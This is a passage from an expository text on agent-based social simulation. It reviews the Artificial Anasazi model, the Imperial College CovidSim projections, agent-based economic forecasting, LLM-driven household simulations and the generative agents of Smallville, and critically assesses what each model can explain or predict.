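An earlier version of the model had produced far too many people, and every attempt to reduce the number made the population collapse too early. Axtell and colleagues therefore let households differ in when they stopped having children and when they died out, and let harvests vary more from place to place. This gave them eight adjustable parameters, and they searched for the values that brought the simulated number of households closest to the archaeological estimate. The best-fitting values cut the average harvest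 to about 60% of its original level and raised the variation in harvests from 0.1 to 0.4.

With these settings, the simulated population rises and falls much as the real one did, but it is too low for the first 200 years and somewhat too high at its peak just after 1100. The simulated settlements cluster along the boundaries between types of land and move north over the centuries, as the real ones did. Archaeologists estimate the real population by counting dwellings and assuming five people to a household.

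The real valley was empty by 1300, but in the simulation a reduced population remains, mostly in small settlements on the good land in the north. Diamond (2002), in *Life with the artificial Anasazi*, called this the main discrepancy. Axtell and colleagues treat it as a finding. If the land could still have fed some of the people, drought alone did not drive everyone out, and there must also have been social reasons for leaving. Perhaps so few people remained that they could not keep up their institutions and decided together to go. Hunger and disease might also have killed more people than the model allows for. The model cannot be used to choose between these explanations, because its households can leave only when they run out of land and cannot make decisions together.

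### The land or the households?

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and tested how much simulating households improved its fit to the archaeological record by comparing it with a simpler calculation. For each year, he counted the plots that could feed a household and took that number, the valley's *carrying capacity*, as the population. Simulating household behaviour improved the fit only modestly over this count. The model's success depended on the two parameters that control the harvests.

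These two parameters matter so much because the first sets how good a plot must be to support a household, and the second sets how many plots are that good. In his own best fit, Janssen multiplied all harvests by 0.56. In an ordinary year, a northern plot with average soil then produces 821 × 0.56, or about 460 kg, which is far too little for a household. Only plots whose soil is at least 74% better than average can support one. When Janssen fitted the carrying capacity alone, he got almost the same values, 0.54 or 0.56 for the average harvest and 0.4 for its variation.

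Population growth probably explains why the households' decisions make so little difference. Under the original settings, a household has a 12.5% chance of producing a new one each year from age 16 to age 30, or nearly two new households in its lifetime. Where there is land to spare, the population nearly doubles with each generation, so within a century or two it reaches the limit the land can support. After that, it rises and falls with that limit. A wide range of household rules would therefore lead to the same population curve, just as Carl would sell his unit to Ann under a wide range of bidding strategies.

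This supports the claim that climate shaped the valley's population, but it weakens the claim that the simulation discovered how people there behaved. Axtell and colleagues had judged their account by the standard of Epstein's motto and written that it "goes a long way toward explaining" the valley's history. Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, argues that it does not, and compares it with the simulation of a car crash. A crash simulation can explain why a windscreen broke, because engineers have measured the car and physicists have confirmed the laws of motion. The household rules have no such support:

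- Nobody can observe the valley's farmers, and they left no documents about how they made decisions.
- Studies of later Pueblo groups may not apply to them, since small farming societies differ widely in how much they share and cooperate.
- Experiments on living people would face the same problem. They would also have to show that a rule holds both for settlers in an empty valley and for families in the middle of a collapse.

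Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the model gives at most a *possible* explanation, since many other rules could produce the same curve. If there are thousands of possible explanations, having one of them is little progress.

Grüne-Yanoff gave thin evidence for all these rival rules. He wrote that Axtell and colleagues had obtained similar results with individuals in place of households, but they had only proposed trying this. Gunaratne, Garibay and Dang (2018) gave better evidence in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*. They doubted that a family would simply take the nearest free plot, so they used a program to search for better rules. It combined nine considerations, such as soil quality, last year's yield, water and the number of households nearby. It kept the rules that brought the simulation closest to the record, then mixed and altered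 them to make new ones. They ran this search twenty times, with 50 rules in each of 100 generations.

| How a household chooses its new plot | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nearest free plot, best earlier result | 733.6 |
| Any plot in a different zone of the valley | 715.5 |
| Highest yield last year | 714.2 |
| Best soil | 706.3 |
| The best rule found, which combines six considerations | 687.1 |

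These rules describe quite different people, but the best one reduces the error by only 6%. Chance alone accounts for differences almost as large. Moving to a different zone was the best rule in four of the twenty searches, with errors ranging from 715 to 753.

Gunaratne and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison. They took the best parameter values for the original model, which Forrest Stonedahl had earlier found with a similar evolutionary search, varied them at random by up to 5%, and ran each of four rules 100 times. The three rules that favoured good soil, alone or together with company or a change of zone, fitted significantly better than the nearest-plot rule. This useful robustness check makes good soil a more plausible motive than distance. But they go too far in saying that households "most likely" chose their land this way, because they compared only rules they had thought of,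 against a single curve that Janssen could nearly match without any households. They also report that families preferred plots further from their old ones, but they give two conflicting definitions of their distance score, one in which nearer plots score higher and one in which they score lower.

Defenders of agent-based modelling have replied that Grüne-Yanoff sets an impossible standard. No social scientist has a complete and confirmed account of how individuals behave, so by this standard nobody has ever given a causal explanation of a social event. They say it should be enough to identify some of the people and processes involved and show how these could have produced the outcome. They are right that the standard is impossible to meet, but their reply doesn't help anyone choose between good soil and short distances as explanations.

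The model does better with a narrower question. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that possible explanations are much easier to sort when someone asks why one thing happened *rather than* another, but says that the modellers had no such contrast in mind. They did have one, because the original purpose, according to Gunaratne and colleagues, was to find out whether environmental change could have emptied the valley. The answer was no. It depends mainly on the estimated harvests, for which there is physical evidence, and hardly at all on how households picked their plots.

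### When the agents' reasoning matters

Gode and Sunder replaced traders with random numbers, and Janssen replaced households with a count of good plots. Any modeller can run a test like this before making agents more sophisticated. If most of the result survives, then the rules of the market or the limits of the land produce it, and cleverer agents would add little. (Whether detailed agents are worth having in general is a wider dispute, which a later section takes up.)

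In both cases, the result that simple agents could reproduce was a total, either of gains or of people. Reasoning matters much more for what each individual gets. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman began with markets in which every trader used the best of a small set of random strategies, so that nobody could gain by switching to another strategy in the set. They then let a program learn by trial and error from a much wider range of strategies, and it found some that earned more. A real market of random bidders would therefore not stay random for long, since anyone who paid attention could profit from the others.

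Reasoning also matters when the value of something depends on what other people will do. Sunder and his colleagues did not allow traders to resell, so a unit was worth a fixed amount to each buyer and it was clear which bids would lose money. Somebody who buys a share to sell next month has to guess what others will pay, so the auction's rules cannot determine which bids will lose money. Uncertainty alone may not upset the result. Sunder reports simulated asset markets in which traders who used biased rules of thumb reached the same equilibrium as traders who handled probabilities correctly. But in simulations of several linked markets, efficiency fell when traders held stocks of goods between one market and the next. The result from a single auction therefore may not extend to a whole economy, which is the subject of the next section.

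Leaving Long House Valley was probably a decision of this kind, because a family's reasons for staying would have depended on who else stayed. Grüne-Yanoff warns against repairing the model with a rule that emigrants pull others after them in growing numbers, since that would assume the exodus instead of explaining it. A threshold like those of Granovetter's rioters would be less circular. Each household would leave once a certain number of its neighbours had gone, and the modeller could see whether the valley emptied. But nobody knows what those thresholds were or can infer them from the maize harvests.

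## Forecasting the COVID-19 epidemic and the economy

Amplifying feedback limits how precisely anyone can predict a riot or a hit song. Epidemics and economies also contain feedback, but modellers have published projections of both, and some of the outcomes are now known. The projections are still hard to judge, because the most famous one described an epidemic that its creators thought unlikely.

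### The Imperial College simulation

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London estimated how many people COVID-19 would kill in Great Britain and the United States, and how much various restrictions would help. The report, published on 16 March, helped to turn British policy towards suppressing the virus. The team's program, now known as CovidSim, was originally a tool for planning for pandemic influenza.

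The program first builds an artificial country. It places people according to maps of population density and groups them into households that match the census. It then assigns them to schools and workplaces of realistic size, within realistic commuting distance. The infection spreads like this:

1. An infectious person meets others at home, at school or work, and at random in the community, where people who live close together meet more often. About a third of infections happen in each of these three settings.
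2. A newly infected person who develops symptoms does so after 5.1 days and becomes infectious 12 hours earlier. People without symptoms become infectious after 4.6 days, and those with symptoms are 50% more infectious.
3. Each person also has a random level of infectiousness. The distribution is so uneven that half of all people are less than a fifth as infectious as the average.
4. Of every 1,000 infected people in Britain, about 44 go to hospital, 13 of those need critical care, and 9 people die. The risk of death ranges from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over 80.
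5. Survivors are immune, at least in the short term.

The team assumed that one infected person would infect 2.4 others in a population without immunity, a number called R0. They based this value on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

Nobody in the simulation decides whether to obey a rule. The modellers set compliance, and its effect on people's contacts, by assumption.

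| Policy | Assumed compliance | Assumed effect on contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days | 70% | Down 75% outside the household |
| Their whole household stays at home for 14 days | 50% | Down 75% in the community, doubled at home |
| People over 70 keep their distance | 75% | Down 50% at work and 75% elsewhere, up 25% at home |
| Everybody keeps their distance | All households | Down 25% at work and 75% in the community, up 25% at home |
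| Schools and most universities close | All schools, 75% of universities | Up 50% at home for students' families, up 25% in the community |

With no restrictions and no change in behaviour, 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States would catch COVID-19. About 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals.

The detailed agents contributed little to these totals. In a population that mixes completely at random, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

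z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

which gives 88% when R0 is 2.4. Households, schools and workplaces therefore changed the size of the epidemic by less than a tenth. The team needed them to work out what would happen if particular places closed.

In the simulations, the best three-month package for slowing the epidemic cut deaths by 49%. It combined isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and distancing by the over-70s, who continued for a fourth month. Surprisingly, when schools also closed, deaths fell by only 29% in one typical scenario. Fewer people caught the disease during the three months, so fewer were immune when the restrictions ended, and a larger second wave followed. Even the best package left peak demand for critical-care beds at eight times the supply, so Ferguson and colleagues recommended suppression, with restrictions for much of the time until a vaccine arrived.

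### Projections that nobody can score

The report projected 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Britain in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Governments imposed controls and people changed their behaviour, so the far lower number of deaths in 2020 does not show whether the projection was accurate.

The British government's web page for the report *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020) describes the results as illustrations of what follows from a set of assumptions and warns readers not to interpret them as a forecast. The government published the page in June, almost three months after its scientific advisers had considered the report.

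Comparing models helps only a little, because agreement between two models can't replace observation. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated that an unrestrained epidemic would cause 250,000 to 470,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, using a model in which contact rates varied with age. Both estimates implied that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

Researchers can still test the assumptions separately, for example by measuring how many infected people die. They can also test the report's suppression scenarios, because Britain did adopt similar policies.

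### Nineteen parameters out of 940

Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues ran such a test in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021). They counted 940 parameters in the program, many of which, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, they tried varying 60 and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a range of plausible values and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined school closures, isolation of cases, household quarantine and general distancing. Schools closed and distancing began when weekly admissions to intensive care passed an upper limit, and both measures ended when admissions fell below a lower one.

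They compared the uncertainty in the inputs with the uncertainty in the outputs using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| | R0 = 2.4, limits of 60 and 15 admissions | R0 = 2.6, limits of 400 and 300 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average variation in the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average variation in predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
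| Share of the variance due to three parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

The three most influential parameters were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and how far distancing reduced people's contacts. The first mattered only early on. The parameters for geography and places had comparatively little effect on total deaths, although they account for much of the program's complexity. So the forecast depended heavily on the modellers' assumptions about human behaviour.

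Report 9 gave a total of 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average over the plausible inputs was almost twice that, and the least likely results were five or six times as high. Edeling and colleagues point out that a minister who saw only the one run for the looser scenario would expect 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With slightly different inputs, the same program reached that number in less than 200 days.

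Even these wide ranges did not match the recorded deaths well. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly, so the real one had probably begun earlier than the report assumed. With R0 at 2.4 and 6.5 days between one infection and the next, cases double about every five days, so an epidemic that starts ten days earlier has nearly four times as many cases on any early date.

Edeling and colleagues note that the Imperial team never claimed their settings would match the death count of the following months. This is fair, but it means no one should have relied on the report's suppression figures to predict that count. The ranges were also too narrow to show what might happen, because they covered only uncertain parameters within a fixed scenario. They left out processes missing from the model and the possibility that the government would act later than planned.

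### People who read the news

In Report 9, the simulated government can respond to the epidemic by switching restrictions on and off, but the simulated public never becomes more cautious on its own. This is an obvious omission, because real people cancel dinners when the news is bad. An epidemic with an R0 of 2.4 stops growing if people cut their infectious contacts by 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, whether they do so because of a law or out of fear.

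This caution creates a damping feedback loop. When cases rise, people stay at home, infections fall, and people relax again. Because hospital admissions and deaths lag behind infections, people are late both to take precautions and to drop them, and the epidemic can come in waves.

More detailed agents do not automatically supply this loop. In *Modeling non-pharmaceutical interventions in the COVID-19 pandemic with survey-based simulations*, Kaffai and Heiberger (2021) drew their agents from a representative German survey, so that the agents' behaviour depended on realistic personal characteristics. They report accurate predictions of transmission in several German states, and found that quarantine and working from home were the most effective measures. But a modeller cannot tell from someone's age and job how much that person will change their habits when deaths double.

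In 2023 Ross Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate a small town of 100 people with an invented virus. Each day they gave the model a description of each person, and its answer determined whether that person stayed at home. One version gave the model no information about the epidemic, a second included the person's own symptoms, and a third also included how widespread the virus was. Agents stayed at home when they were ill and when cases rose. In the third version, this flattened the epidemic curve, and infections came in several waves.

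The agents isolated when cases rose without a rule telling them to, which is an advance on assuming compliance. But a modeller could also produce waves of infection with one line of code that makes contacts fall in proportion to reported cases. It is harder to determine how much contacts should fall, and agents that behave plausibly may still be far too cautious or not cautious enough. The language model was also trained on text written during the pandemic. Giving the virus an invented name does not remove what the model learned about lockdowns, so data leakage could explain some of the realism.

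Ayush Chopra and colleagues scaled the method up to a city in 2024, simulating 8.4 million New Yorkers. As in the simulation of Chicago's neighbourhoods, similar people shared an answer from the model. The researchers asked it how likely each type of person was to isolate or go to work, then drew each individual's decision at random from that probability, so people of the same type differed only by chance. They compared these agents with rule-based ones on waves of disease and unemployment in New York. Because these waves had already happened, the test cannot show how well the agents would respond to a new disease.

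### Forecasting the Austrian economy

Economic forecasts are easier to score than epidemic forecasts, because official statistics come out every quarter and the forecasts are not expected to prevent the outcomes they predict. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, a review, traces attempts to forecast the economy with agent-based models to Barbara Bergmann, whose 1974 model of workers, firms, a bank and a government fitted American statistics from 1967 to 1970. Little forecasting followed, and as late as 2009 the economists Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley thought useful agent-based forecasts might be possible in principle but would be an ambitious undertaking.

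Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, took up the challenge for Austria. They gave every person and company its own agent, so there are nearly nine million people and more than half a million firms in 62 industries. Most parameters come directly from official records. The unemployed, for instance, receive 36% of their previous wage, and each industry buys from the others in the proportions given by the national *input–output table*, which records what every industry buys from every other. Each simulated quarter goes as follows:

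1. Firms and households estimate growth and inflation.
2. The program draws random shocks to these expectations, to foreign trade and to government spending.
3. Firms look for loans and workers.
4. Firms produce, and customers choose sellers at random, with larger and cheaper firms more likely to attract them.
5. Everyone's accounts are brought up to date, and firms with negative equity go bankrupt.

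One firm's bankruptcy can cause others. Its workers lose their income and spend less, its suppliers lose a customer, and banks that have written off its loans may lend less. Taxes and benefits reduce the effect.

Poledna and colleagues compared the model with two standard types of forecasting model. *Vector autoregressions* are statistical models that estimate how each of several quantities depends on recent values of all of them. *Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* models, which central banks use widely, derive the economy's path from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead and usually understand how the economy works. The researchers started forecasts from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. From each quarter, they ran 500 simulations up to twelve quarters ahead and averaged the results. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which squares the errors before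 averaging them, so large errors count for more.

They concluded that their model could "compete with" standard models in forecasting output, inflation, household consumption and investment. In a working paper with the same title, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) had also claimed that it could "significantly outperform" those models in the long run, but the published abstract omits this claim.

A draw is still a respectable result for a model with millions of agents, since a common complaint is that so many parameters would let it fit any past and predict nothing. However, the agents' expectations come from a statistical forecasting rule. Every firm and household expects

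next quarter's output = α × this quarter's output + β

with output in logarithms, and re-estimates α and β as new figures arrive. α is usually close to 1, so agents expect output to keep growing much as it has been. Firms plan production accordingly, which helps to make the expectation come true. A simple rule of this kind was also one of the benchmarks, so the simulation's accuracy may owe a good deal to the rule inside its agents.

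### Do the agents improve the forecast?

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended the Austrian model to all 38 OECD member countries, most of them rich, and added housing markets and households with different incomes and wealth. It reports that the new model significantly outperformed both the original and the simple one-variable rule. The new model forecast Austrian consumption well from 2015 to 2018, but every model in the comparison failed to forecast investment.

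*Forecasting economic crises*, published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, reports that a model of the euro area beat its benchmarks and predicted the start of the Great Recession of 2008 without any outside shock. That would be a major achievement, because standard models are usually worst at turning points. But the modellers already knew when the recession had begun. In an out-of-sample test the program does not use later data, but researchers may still prefer, perhaps without noticing, a design that works for a crisis they remember. The most convincing evidence would be forecasts published before the next recession, along with a record of how often the model predicts recessions that don't occur.

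Another 2026 study, *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, found that most of the agents' behaviour may be unnecessary. Its Austrian model uses the same kind of input–output table as Poledna and colleagues' model and also assumes that firms need their inputs in fixed proportions, but almost everything else differs. Its firms are born, compete and die, and it leaves out the learning rule for expectations and most of the detailed data. The forecasts were competitive with those of the larger model, which needed about 183,000 times as many agent steps. The smaller model's developers conclude that the accuracy comes from the table rather than from the agents' behaviour.

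This resembles Janssen's finding that a count of good plots could almost replace the farming households of Long House Valley. The conclusion is plausible but goes further than the comparison supports. The two models may forecast equally well because they share a table, or because Austrian output grew smoothly for most of the period, so that many methods would have done about as well. To separate these explanations, someone could run the small model with the table's entries scrambled and see how much worse its forecasts get.

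The British pandemic model of Anton Pichler and colleagues is independent evidence that links between industries matter. In May 2020, while Britain was still in lockdown, they forecast that its output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official figure was 22.1%. The median forecast from other forecasters was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England forecast a fall of about 30%.

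The model by Pichler and colleagues follows whole industries, not individual firms. Each industry holds stocks of its inputs and loses workers, customers or suppliers as the lockdown takes effect. The team asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without. A steelworks, for example, needs iron ore every day but can manage for months without restaurants or management consultants. When the model treated every input as essential, as the Austrian models do, the simulated shutdown spread much too far.

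This is the clearest success for agent-based models in economics, because the forecast came before the result. But it covered only one quarter in one country, and the modellers already knew which industries had closed. They had to predict how a known shock would spread over a few weeks, which is much easier than predicting that a shock would come.

Central banks have begun to take part in this work, though much of it answers "what if" questions instead of forecasting. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), free software for building models like the Austrian one, cites a 2021 Bank of Italy working paper that used simulated property buyers to study lending rules, and a 2025 study of how such rules affect British housing. Cars Hommes, one of the economists behind the Austrian model, is also affiliated with the Bank of Canada, and he and colleagues applied the approach to Canadian inflation after the pandemic.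 According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), they attributed the inflation first to the cost of inputs, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from other firms as the economy reopened. A forecasting record alone would not confirm this explanation of past inflation.

### Five hundred million personas

Researchers have also used language models to simulate household finances. In *S2-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere, built 500 million synthetic Chinese households. Each has 36 characteristics, such as age, income, debts and attitudes, based on survey data. The largest simulation used 12 million of them. A small language model, trained on 2.9 million answers to financial questions, selected each household's actions, and ordinary accounting code calculated the consequences month by month. The model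 made 24 million decisions in four hours because it scores a short list of options without writing out any reasoning.

Each simulated household could postpone a large purchase or borrow to pay for half or all of it. Raising both the price and the credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan increased average spending over a year by 2,887 yuan and the share of households that defaulted by 1.7 percentage points. All 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over postponed the purchase in both cases. Real pensioners are unlikely to all make the same choice, and Li and colleagues advise checking this behaviour before using the simulation to forecast demand.

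More worryingly, in a robustness check on a smaller set of scenarios, a similar increase in the price and credit limit raised average spending by 17,148 yuan when the language model received its instructions in English, but by 1,194 yuan when it received them in Chinese. The households and the accounting rules were the same.

The personas carry some information. For survey respondents who were not in its training data, the model chose the recorded answer 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always giving the most common answer to each question. When the model was given another respondent's persona, its accuracy fell below 71.8%.

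Li and colleagues also compared forecasts with the actual spending of 1,060 urban households in 2018, when China cut income tax from October. All the forecasts used each household's earlier spending for the first eight months and simulated the last four. The table includes two larger language models, the small one, and a "rational" household that plans its saving optimally. The average household actually spent 99,301 yuan.

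| Method | Average error (yuan) | Average predicted spending (yuan) | Change in spending due to the tax cut (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume spending stays as it was | 52,421 | not given | none |
| Rational household | 53,128 | 92,840 | +250 |
| Language model, 9 billion parameters | 51,312 | 79,746 | −904 |
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | 53,990 | 90,544 | +503 |
| Small language model | 72,430 | 116,041 | −2,006 |

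The 9-billion-parameter model has the lowest error, but it beats the assumption of no change by only 2%, and its average forecast is a fifth too low. In its simulation, a tax cut worth 221 yuan over the period implausibly makes households spend 904 yuan less. A finance ministry that chose this model for its accuracy would conclude that tax cuts reduce spending. The small model, the kind that made decisions for 12 million households, did worst. Using millions of agents reduces random variation in an average but does not correct an error they all share.

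### Should modellers forecast at all?

Epstein regards prediction as only one of many reasons to build a model. In 2019 Bruce Edmonds, a British specialist in social simulation, and several colleagues argued that each purpose needs its own kind of evidence, and that modellers too often build a model for one purpose and defend it as if it served another. For them, a model predicts only if it can reliably anticipate data that nobody has yet seen, accurately enough to be useful, so fitting past data does not count as prediction.

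Gary Polhill and colleagues were more hopeful in 2021, at least about the short term. They argued that complexity alone does not make prediction impossible. A model may be able to rule out some outcomes even when the result depends on accidents. They saw "wicked" problems as a greater obstacle, because people disagree about what the problem is and society produces new things that the model cannot represent. In early 2020, for example, no epidemic model could have included the particular vaccines or variants that shaped the following year.

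The British lockdown forecast meets Edmonds's standard, though one success does not establish reliability. The Austrian and euro-area results are promising, but they come from tests against outcomes that were already known. CovidSim's suppression scenarios fail the standard, which does not apply to its no-action scenario.

Polhill's more modest aim suits Report 9 better. The report's most useful conclusion was that the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals even if it were slowed. The estimated demand for beds was eight times the supply, so even an error of a factor of three would not have changed the conclusion. Voluntary caution by the public could have changed it, but the model left this out.

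Epstein is right that a model can be valuable without forecasting, but ministers who have to choose a policy will treat a published death toll as a forecast, whatever its label. It is better to state the model's assumptions in advance, give a range that allows for human reactions as well as uncertain parameters, and report how accurate a simple guess would have been. Modellers can reasonably forecast next quarter's economic output once they know which industries have closed. They have no comparable record of forecasting deaths over two years, which depend on how millions of people and their government respond to the epidemic, and perhaps to the forecast itself.

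## Agents with memory and reasoning: Smallville and simulated interviewees

In CovidSim, the modellers set the percentage of simulated people who comply with a lockdown. These people don't remember earlier epidemics, hear from relatives that the rules aren't being enforced, or feel ashamed to be seen at a party. Critics have made similar complaints about rule-based agents for decades.

The full objection is that such agents lack beliefs, memory, language, norms and the ability to reinterpret their situation. Epstein's rebels count the police they can see, whereas real protesters act on what they think the police will do. A household in Long House Valley has a record of last year's harvest but not of the drought before it, and cannot talk to its neighbours about leaving. Schelling's movers have preferences, but no sense that moving away might be disgraceful. People also change how they see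 a situation, as when mourners at a funeral come to see themselves as a protest march, but each member of Granovetter's crowd keeps the same threshold throughout. The sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Thomas made this last point in 1928, arguing that people respond to a situation as they define it, so even a mistaken definition has real consequences.

A modeller can add any of these things to a rule-based agent, one at a time, but has to decide in advance what the agent can remember and what it can conclude from those memories.

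### Simple first or detailed first?

Modellers disagree about whether this is a fault. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for his computer tournaments on cooperation, defended simple agents in 1997 with the slogan "keep it simple, stupid", or KISS. He argued that a model's assumptions should be simple even if its results are complex. A surprising result is useful only if the researcher can work out what caused it, and nobody can do that with a model too complicated to hold in mind.

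Edmonds and Moss (2004), in *From KISS to KIDS*, proposed the opposite order under the slogan "Keep it Descriptive Stupid". The modeller starts with the most direct representation of the target, using the widest possible range of evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplifies later, only where the model and the evidence justify it. Their example was a simulation of household water use in which people influence one another.

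Both sides can end up with a simple model, so they mostly disagree about whether to start with one or to start with detail and simplify. A model that starts simple can succeed for the wrong reason. Agents that align with their neighbours march like locusts, and that success would give a modeller no reason to look for a different rule. Starting with detail avoids this problem. Somebody had to build the simulated households of Long House Valley before Janssen could show that they added little to the model's fit.

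But it is hard to work out what each rule contributes in a detailed model. Testing every combination of three optional rules takes eight versions of the program, and testing every combination of twenty takes over a million. Edmonds himself says in *Model Purpose and Complexity* that a model is a tool and not a picture of its target, which suggests that neither slogan is right for every purpose. A modeller who wants to know whether a mechanism *could* produce segregation should probably start simple, but one who advises a particular water company should not.

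### Earlier attempts at richer agents

Some researchers gave agents more elaborate reasoning well before language models could help. *Belief-desire-intention* designs, which draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work of the 1980s, give an agent lists of what it takes to be true and what it wants, along with the plans it has committed to. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, checks whether its current plan still makes sense, and, if not, picks another from a library of plans. A simulated evacuee that intends to leave by the bridge will keep heading there unless it learns that the bridge is closed.

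*Cognitive architectures* such as Soar and ACT-R aim to reproduce the general mechanisms of thought, including short-term and long-term memory. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, recount that researchers used them to create opponents in shooting games and pilots in air-combat training. These agents were robust for their time, but they could only carry out procedures that people had written by hand and could not devise new ones.

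Epstein made his own attempt in a 2013 book, *Agent_Zero*. His agent has a level of fear V, which it learns from bad experiences, and an estimate P of how dangerous the world is, based on what it has seen nearby. It also picks up the dispositions of others, each with a weight w:

D = V + P + Σ wⱼ(Vⱼ + Pⱼ)

The agent acts, for instance by attacking a village, when D passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two soldiers who have survived ambushes each have V + P = 0.4. They give each other a weight of 0.1, so each has a D of 0.44 and holds back. A third soldier has experienced no danger and has V + P = 0, but gives each of the other two a weight of 0.7. This soldier's D is 0.56, so he or she attacks first, with no earlier attack to imitate.

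Few modellers adopted any of these designs, probably for practical reasons. Somebody has to write every plan in the library. Each extra faculty needs parameters, such as the speed at which a villager learns fear, and there is rarely any data for them. The agents take longer to run, and when the group does something surprising, there are more possible causes to check. Even with the extra faculties, the agents couldn't hold a conversation.

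### How the agents of Smallville work

Park and colleagues replaced the handwritten procedures with the language model GPT-3.5, an early version of ChatGPT. They built Smallville, a cartoon town in the style of the video game *The Sims*, and put 25 agents in it. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves his family and likes the old couple next door.

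A language model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, and a record of two days of an agent's life was too long to fit into a prompt. Each prompt could therefore include only selected parts of the agent's past.

Everything an agent perceives goes into its *memory stream*, a list of plain English sentences with the time of each one. When the agent has to decide something, the program scores every memory and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

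score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is created. The model gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone out an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current question, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The program then rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

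Suppose Isabella, who runs the café, is wondering who could help her decorate it for a party, and she has only three memories. The table gives invented raw values, with rescaled values in brackets.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.00) | 0.15 (0.00) | 1.00 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 10 (0.59) | 3 (0.40) | 0.45 (0.50) | 1.49 |
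| Isabella and Maria talked about planning a party | 24 (0.00) | 6 (1.00) | 0.75 (1.00) | 2.00 |

The conversation about the party comes first although it is the oldest memory. Because of the rescaling, however, a drop in recency of only 11% after a day lowers the score here by a full point, as much as the whole difference between a trivial event and an important one.

Agents with only raw memories made shallow choices. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he picked the neighbour he ran into most often, though the two barely spoke. The researchers therefore added *reflection*, which runs whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. This happened two or three times a day. The program gives the language model the agent's last 100 memories and prompts it for three general questions that those memories could answer.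 It then retrieves memories relevant to each question, prompts the model for insights, and stores these in the memory stream with references to the evidence. One insight in Klaus's stream was that he was devoted to his research. With reflection, he chose Maria, who was also doing research.

*Planning* keeps the agent consistent over time. Without it, Klaus ate lunch at noon, half past twelve and one, because lunch seemed sensible each time. Each morning the language model sketches the day in five to eight parts, then divides them into hour-long blocks and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. During the day, the program describes what the agent sees and prompts the model to decide whether the agent should continue or react. If the agent reacts, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. If two agents talk, the model writes each line using the speaker's memories of the other.

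Each agent adds its reflections and plans back to its memory stream, so they affect what it later retrieves and concludes. This creates a feedback loop inside each agent, in addition to any between agents.

### The Valentine's Day party

Park and colleagues gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and Maria a crush on Klaus. Over two days of game time, Isabella invited people she met, and Maria helped decorate the café and asked Klaus to come. Twelve agents heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

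News of another agent's candidacy for mayor spread from one agent to eight. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the number who knew each other rose from about 50 to about 222. The researchers checked these results against the agents' memory streams and found the conversation in which each agent had heard about the party, which makes the chain of invitations unusually easy to follow.

No rule required the agents to spread news of a party, so the spread is emergent in the sense used for Reynolds's flock. It is less impressive as an explanation, because a simple rumour model would also spread an invitation through a small town, and nobody knows whether 13 informed people out of 25 is a realistic number. The run also cost thousands of dollars and took several days, which discourages the repeated runs a modeller needs to see the range of outcomes.

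To test what each part of the design contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents with and without those parts, asking questions such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning. One hundred people each watched a replay of an agent's life and ranked the answers by how believable they were. A rating system like the one used for chess players turned the ranks into scores. The full design scored 29.9, against 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without reflection, planning or memories. Under the rating system's default settings, these scores mean that raters would prefer the full design to the one without memories about nine times in ten, and to the one without reflection alone about seven times in ten. Answers by paid workers who had watched the replay and played the agent scored 23.0, though the researchers did not intend these as the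 best that people could do.

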